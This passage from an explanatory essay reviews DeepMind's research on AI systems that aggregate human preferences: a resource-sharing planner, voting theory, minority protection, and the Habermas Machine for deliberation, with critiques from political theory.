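For the group's next large experiment, the researchers went back to writing the objective themselves. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Köster, Pîslar and colleagues studied a common-pool resource, a shared stock that people can exhaust, such as a fishery. A planner hands out resources from a pool of 200 units to four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest to the pool with 40% added. If the players keep too much, the pool empties and the game ends.

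The researchers trained their AI planner to maximise the total amount that players took home over the whole game. One player taking home 100 coins counted the same as four taking home 25 each. The researchers call this target the actual long-term welfare of the group, and describe the earlier use of votes as one of several "simplifying assumptions" that the new approach removes. But equating welfare with total earnings is a value judgement of the kind that Democratic AI was supposed to spare researchers.

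In the first experiment, the planner earned players about 150% more than the proportional rule, the best of the standard rules, which gave each player resources in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round. It also left players more equal than that rule did, although no one had trained it for equality. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round got nothing for the rest of the game. The AI, which had a memory this time, typically cut such players off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. The network behind the HCRM could not have learned to do this, because the researchers had given it no memory.

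Köster, Pîslar and colleagues then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. Their rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and it becomes more generous as the pool fills by giving more weight to equal shares. That weight is (R/200)^22, where R is the number of units in the pool. It is about 10% with 180 units and 32% with 190, and only a full pool of 200 is shared equally.

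In a test with 80 groups under each rule, a retrained AI planner earned players more in total, while the handmade rule left them more equal. The players clearly preferred the handmade rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more eager to play under it again.

These were ratings on a five-point scale from people who had each played under only one of the two rules, so nobody chose between them as voters had in 2022. Players under the handmade rule read how it worked, while those under the AI's rule read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a description the researchers had deliberately kept vague. This difference in what players were told may explain some of the preference.

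Even so, the result supports the original argument for votes, since the rule that did best by the researchers' formula was not the one people liked best. It also suggests that people may value understanding a rule, which neither total earnings nor the 2022 voting formula took into account. The researchers did not train a planner on votes in this game, so it is unknown whether votes would have led an AI to something like the rule people preferred.

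## How to combine the preferences of people who disagree

Köster and colleagues asked players to choose between two referees by vote, and theory supports majority rule when there are only two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions: it gives a result for any set of ballots, even if that result is a tie; it treats all voters alike; it treats both options alike; and if the options are tied, a single voter who changes sides breaks the tie. A two-thirds requirement, for example, fails the third condition because it favours the status quo over the proposed change.

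### Three options or more

With a third option, majorities can run in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. The investors from the opening example can produce such a circle if Carla stays at home. Anna invested 4 of her 10 coins, Ben invested all 4 of his, and Dev kept his 4. Ranked by what each rule would pay them, their preferences look like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
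|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | By coins (6.4) | Equal shares (4) | By fraction (3.4) |
| Ben | By fraction (8.4) | By coins (6.4) | Equal shares (4) |
| Dev | Equal shares (4) | By fraction (0) | By coins (0) |

Dev gets nothing under payment by fraction or payment by coins, but he might prefer payment by fraction because it would reward him better if he ever invested. In that case, Anna and Ben prefer payment by coins to equal shares, Anna and Dev prefer equal shares to payment by fraction, and Ben and Dev prefer payment by fraction to payment by coins. Every rule loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner.

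In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings fully avoids this kind of trouble. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. It seems reasonable to require that the group rank X above Y if everyone does, and that the group's order of X and Y depend only on how individuals order those two. Arrow showed that the only methods that meet both requirements copy the ranking of one person, a dictator. The Borda score, for instance, fails the second requirement, because a third option can change which of the other two comes out ahead.

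Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in the 1970s. If a voting method picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge these limits in their review, and mention restricting the options as one of the unattractive ways to avoid them.

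Köster and colleagues avoided this problem in the voting by never asking a player to choose among more than two referees. It could still have arisen in training, where the AI competed against only one rival, the liberal egalitarian rule. If majority preferences were cyclical, a rule that beat this rival might have lost to another rule that the rival could beat.

In the preprint, Köster and colleagues report that they found no circles in the simulated elections that picked this rival. In their table of results for nine of the competing rules, liberal egalitarian beat all eight others, though it won only 50.6% of votes against a rule halfway between itself and libertarian. With real voters, the HCRM won more votes than each of the three standard rules, so it would come first among the four however the others fared against one another.

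This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every virtual player voted by the same formula. Theorists also most expect majority votes to go in circles when people are dividing money. If four people have split 16 coins equally, three of them can vote to take everything from the fourth and have about 5.3 each. The fourth can then propose giving 7 coins each to two of the three, keeping 2, and leaving the last person with nothing. That proposal also wins by three votes to one, and the person left with nothing can make a new offer in turn, so the voting can go on forever.

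The designer network couldn't make such offers. It treated all seats alike and the three tail players had equal endowments, so it could favour one tail player over another only if they had contributed different amounts. The equal treatment that the researchers built in probably did a lot to prevent circles. Groups in which all four players have different endowments would be a harder test.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

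For the last four rounds, the computer drew the referee by lottery, and each referee's chance equalled its share of the group's votes. A vote of three to one gave the more popular referee a 75% chance, and only a unanimous vote made the result certain.

This is equivalent to drawing one of the four ballots from a hat. Each vote adds 25 percentage points to the chance that the referee it names is chosen, whatever the other players do, so voting for the referee you like less only makes the one you prefer less likely to win. Köster and colleagues conclude that there was "no opportunity to vote strategically".

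Honest voting is also best in an ordinary majority vote between two options, but a single vote often changes nothing there because the other votes have already decided the result. The lottery gave every player a reason to think about their choice. Under the lottery, honest voting would still be best with ten referees on the ballot, since Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem covers only methods that don't use chance. The lottery is tolerable for four rounds of a game but not for choosing a tax code, because a group that rejects a referee by three to one still gets it a quarter of the time.

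The AI was trained to maximize the total number of predicted votes, not the number of groups in which it won a majority, so its objective was not strictly majoritarian. If only majorities had counted, the head player's vote would have added nothing once the three tail players had voted for the AI's design. Under the actual objective, the head player's vote counted as much as anyone's, although the AI could still give it up to gain more votes from other players.

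People may have a reason to play dishonestly even when they have none to vote that way. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know an AI will learn from their behaviour may try to influence the rule it learns. For example, rich players could hold back coins to teach the AI that they contribute only when it treats them generously.

### The player who loses the vote

Köster and colleagues themselves raise the best-known objection to majority rule. Democratic AI may inherit the "tyranny of the majority", in which most people benefit at the expense of a minority. They offer two replies.

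Köster and colleagues say the problem of a majority exploiting a minority is "less acute" in their game, because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one. If the majority exploits anyone, it exploits the richest player, who got the extra coins by chance. Many people will find that acceptable, but the researchers admit that it doesn't carry over to other uses of the method.

Their other reply is that designers could add protections to the AI's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. In the preprint they suggest combining votes with constraints that encourage fairness or protect specific groups, but say they neither advocate nor oppose this. Such constraints would probably work, but somebody would have to decide which groups deserve protection and how many votes to give up for it.

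The head player was also protected by the power to stop contributing, which neither reply mentions. The rule trained on rational players showed that neglecting the head player loses votes even among the majority, so to win the tail players' votes, an AI has to keep the head player reasonably content.

Many minorities have no such power. If three players have 10 coins each, the fourth has 2, and all contribute everything, the fourth player's withdrawal shrinks the fund only from 51.2 coins to 48. The other three could take everything this player contributes and be barely worse off if the contributions stopped. Prisoners, small ethnic groups and people who depend on public care are often in a similar position, since the majority loses little when they refuse to cooperate. The experiments show that vote-seeking can protect a minority whose money the majority needs, but they did not cover other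 minorities.

### What democracy adds to voting

Sætra and colleagues object to the name "Democratic AI" and describe the approach as experimental economics coupled with machine learning. They draw on three traditions in political theory to show what it leaves out.

Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders for the right to govern. Voters choose a government and then let it govern, and the prospect of the next election gives leaders a reason to govern well. Sætra and colleagues object that an algorithm searching for popular policies leaves out leadership and the strategic decisions that go with it.

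Robert Dahl stressed the role of organised groups, such as unions and campaigns, in making parts of the electorate heard. Sætra and colleagues admit that powerful groups can gain too much influence, but they think democracy needs such groups. Organising matters particularly for minorities, because a group that would lose every vote can still win allies or trade its support on one issue for help on another. The head player could not do either of these things, having only one vote on one question and no way to talk to the other players.

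The third tradition is deliberative democracy, which builds on the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its ideal is a debate that the better argument wins, no matter how persuasive or well-resourced the people making it are. Sætra and colleagues draw on this tradition when they complain that adding up votes leaves people no chance to change their minds. They add a warning from Chantal Mouffe, a critic of Habermas who sees politics as power and conflict and thinks that some tensions should not be reconciled.

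They worry that people who hear of "Democratic AI" will confuse it with democracy in general, and that AI will gradually enter political decisions without enough debate. Power would then pass to the companies that own the data and the computers, which they think would be closer to oligarchy. They ask AI researchers to work with political philosophers and to explore how AI could help people understand one another and deliberate.

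The objections about leadership and organised groups apply more to the name "Democratic AI" than to the method. Köster and colleagues wanted to leave the final decision to elected representatives, and no one would expect political parties to form in a half-hour game. The objection about deliberation is more serious because it challenges the assumption that the players' votes are the right thing for the AI to learn from.

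Three years later, Tacchetti, Köster and their co-authors largely agreed. They listed deliberation, institutions and representative leadership among the things that training on votes leaves out. They also said that the simple majority rule used in 2022 risked disenfranchising people with legitimate minority views. They suggested more careful selection of participants, more sophisticated voting rules, and AI that helps people reach agreement by discussing a question in ordinary language.

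### From votes to written opinions

DeepMind researchers were already working on the last of these in 2022. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which Köster co-wrote, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an early system by Michiel Bakker and colleagues. Bakker's team, which included Balaguer, fine-tuned a language model to find agreement among people with different views, and compared several ways of combining how much each person would like a statement. These ranged from a utilitarian function, which gives everyone's preferences equal weight, to a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which considers only the person who likes the statement least.

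Suppose four people rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement B at 6. The utilitarian function ranks A higher because its ratings total 37, compared with 30 for B. The Rawlsian function ranks B higher because its lowest rating is 6, compared with 1 for A. Unlike a majority vote, both functions reflect how strongly people feel.

Combining people's ratings makes sense only if one person's 9 means the same as another's. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call this assumption questionable and note that relying on it may reward people who exaggerate. Under the Rawlsian function, someone who gives 0 to everything except their favourite can nearly dictate the result.

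The group's next system used rankings, which don't record strength of feeling, so people can't exaggerate it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, including Köster, named it the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). It drafts a statement that a small group, usually of five, can endorse on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

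Each person first writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and keeps the top statement. It repeats this several times, and the group members rank the resulting statements themselves. They then write critiques of the winning statement, the system drafts new statements in response, and the group ranks those too.

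The researchers apply the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs, to both the simulated and the real rankings. An option that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the weakest one. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method disregards the narrowest result, so A wins even though five of the nine prefer C to A. The researchers chose this method because near-identical statements do not split the vote, which is useful when a language model has written 16 similar ones.

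| | Democratic AI (2022) | Habermas Machine (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Their play under two referees, and a vote | Written opinions, rankings and critiques |
| What the AI produces | A rule for sharing money | A statement in words |
| How it predicts votes | One formula, applied to each player's payouts | A model that reads each person's opinion |
| How it combines them | Adds up the votes | Schulze method |
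| What depends on the result | Players' earnings | Only the wording of the statement |

The Habermas Machine kept the simulated election from the earlier project. In both systems, a model stands in for each person and votes on options the AI has generated. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the election was the part of the Habermas Machine most responsible for statements that people endorsed.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a group member who had trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus for winning. They preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Revisions that took account of the critiques also did better than revisions that ignored them, so people didn't prefer the revised statements just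 because they came later.

People's opinions also changed. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, showed a similar increase, though nobody changed their view on Brexit.

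This partly answers the deliberative objection, because the system no longer treats preferences as fixed. But the participants never talk to one another, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that they may therefore miss the trust and empathy that people build face to face. The new system also lacks an advantage of the old one, in which participants had to live with what they endorsed.

### Does the Habermas Machine protect minorities?

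Tessler and colleagues say that the machine avoids the tyranny of the majority. To check, they used software that turns text into numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to either side. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. The weight of their opinions was also 29% in the first statements, and rose to 36% after the critiques.

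People's own views still moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether their statements included the minority view.

A weight of 36% is an average, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that minorities need a guarantee that holds in every discussion. The paper calls the Schulze method "inherently majoritarian" because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In its example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters don't care which neutral statement they get, but slightly more than half of them prefer the insult, so the Schulze method picks it. The method's resistance to vote-splitting makes this worse, since the 99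 neutral statements together count for no more than one would.

Chooi and colleagues propose the proportional veto core, a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin devised in 1981. It gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better. In a discussion among five people with 16 statements, any one person could block their three least favourite. Two people could block a statement if they agreed that ten others were better. At least one statement always survives the vetoes.

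A veto like this would have suited the investment game too. It would protect a player with 2 coins as much as one with 10, because it doesn't depend on how much the others need that player's money.

But it depends on the list of alternatives. If a language model writes mostly statements that favour the majority, the minority will use up its veto on the worst of them and still get a bad one. Chooi and colleagues say that designers must carefully choose a source of statements that voters broadly accept, and voting can't make that choice for them either. Their evidence also comes from simulated people, whose preferences they generated with ChatGPT. In those tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but only when the researchers had tuned them to the population.

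MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises a different criticism, by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg. They suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding design choices such as the ranking method. If so, some of the agreement it produced came from misunderstanding how it works.

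### The researchers' present view

In their 2026 essay, Tessler, Evans and colleagues no longer present any single way of combining preferences as the right one. They describe the aggregation rule as a "transparent lever" that designers can adjust, for instance to amplify minority voices. They add that, besides a fair count, the process needs drafts that cover the range of opinion in the group and a model that predicts everyone's rankings equally accurately. Such accuracy is doubtful for people who write in non-standard English. One remedy they suggest is to show people the predictions and let them correct the mistakes.

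They hope such systems can ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Mass voting includes everyone equally but involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates well but has few seats. For a town of 1,000 residents, they imagine 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters.

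The seating plan would greatly affect the result. If every stage followed the majority, 216 residents could outvote the other 784 by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A minority with three seats at every table might lose all influence at the first stage. So the case for protecting minorities gets stronger as the system grows.

The essay does not resolve how to keep people honest. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect that some would learn to manipulate it with practice, especially if real political decisions depended on the result. Someone might write a more extreme opinion than they hold to move the statement toward their view. In the 2022 game, a player could see that an honest vote was the best one, but nobody has shown that honesty is also best when written opinions pass through two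 language models and a Schulze count.
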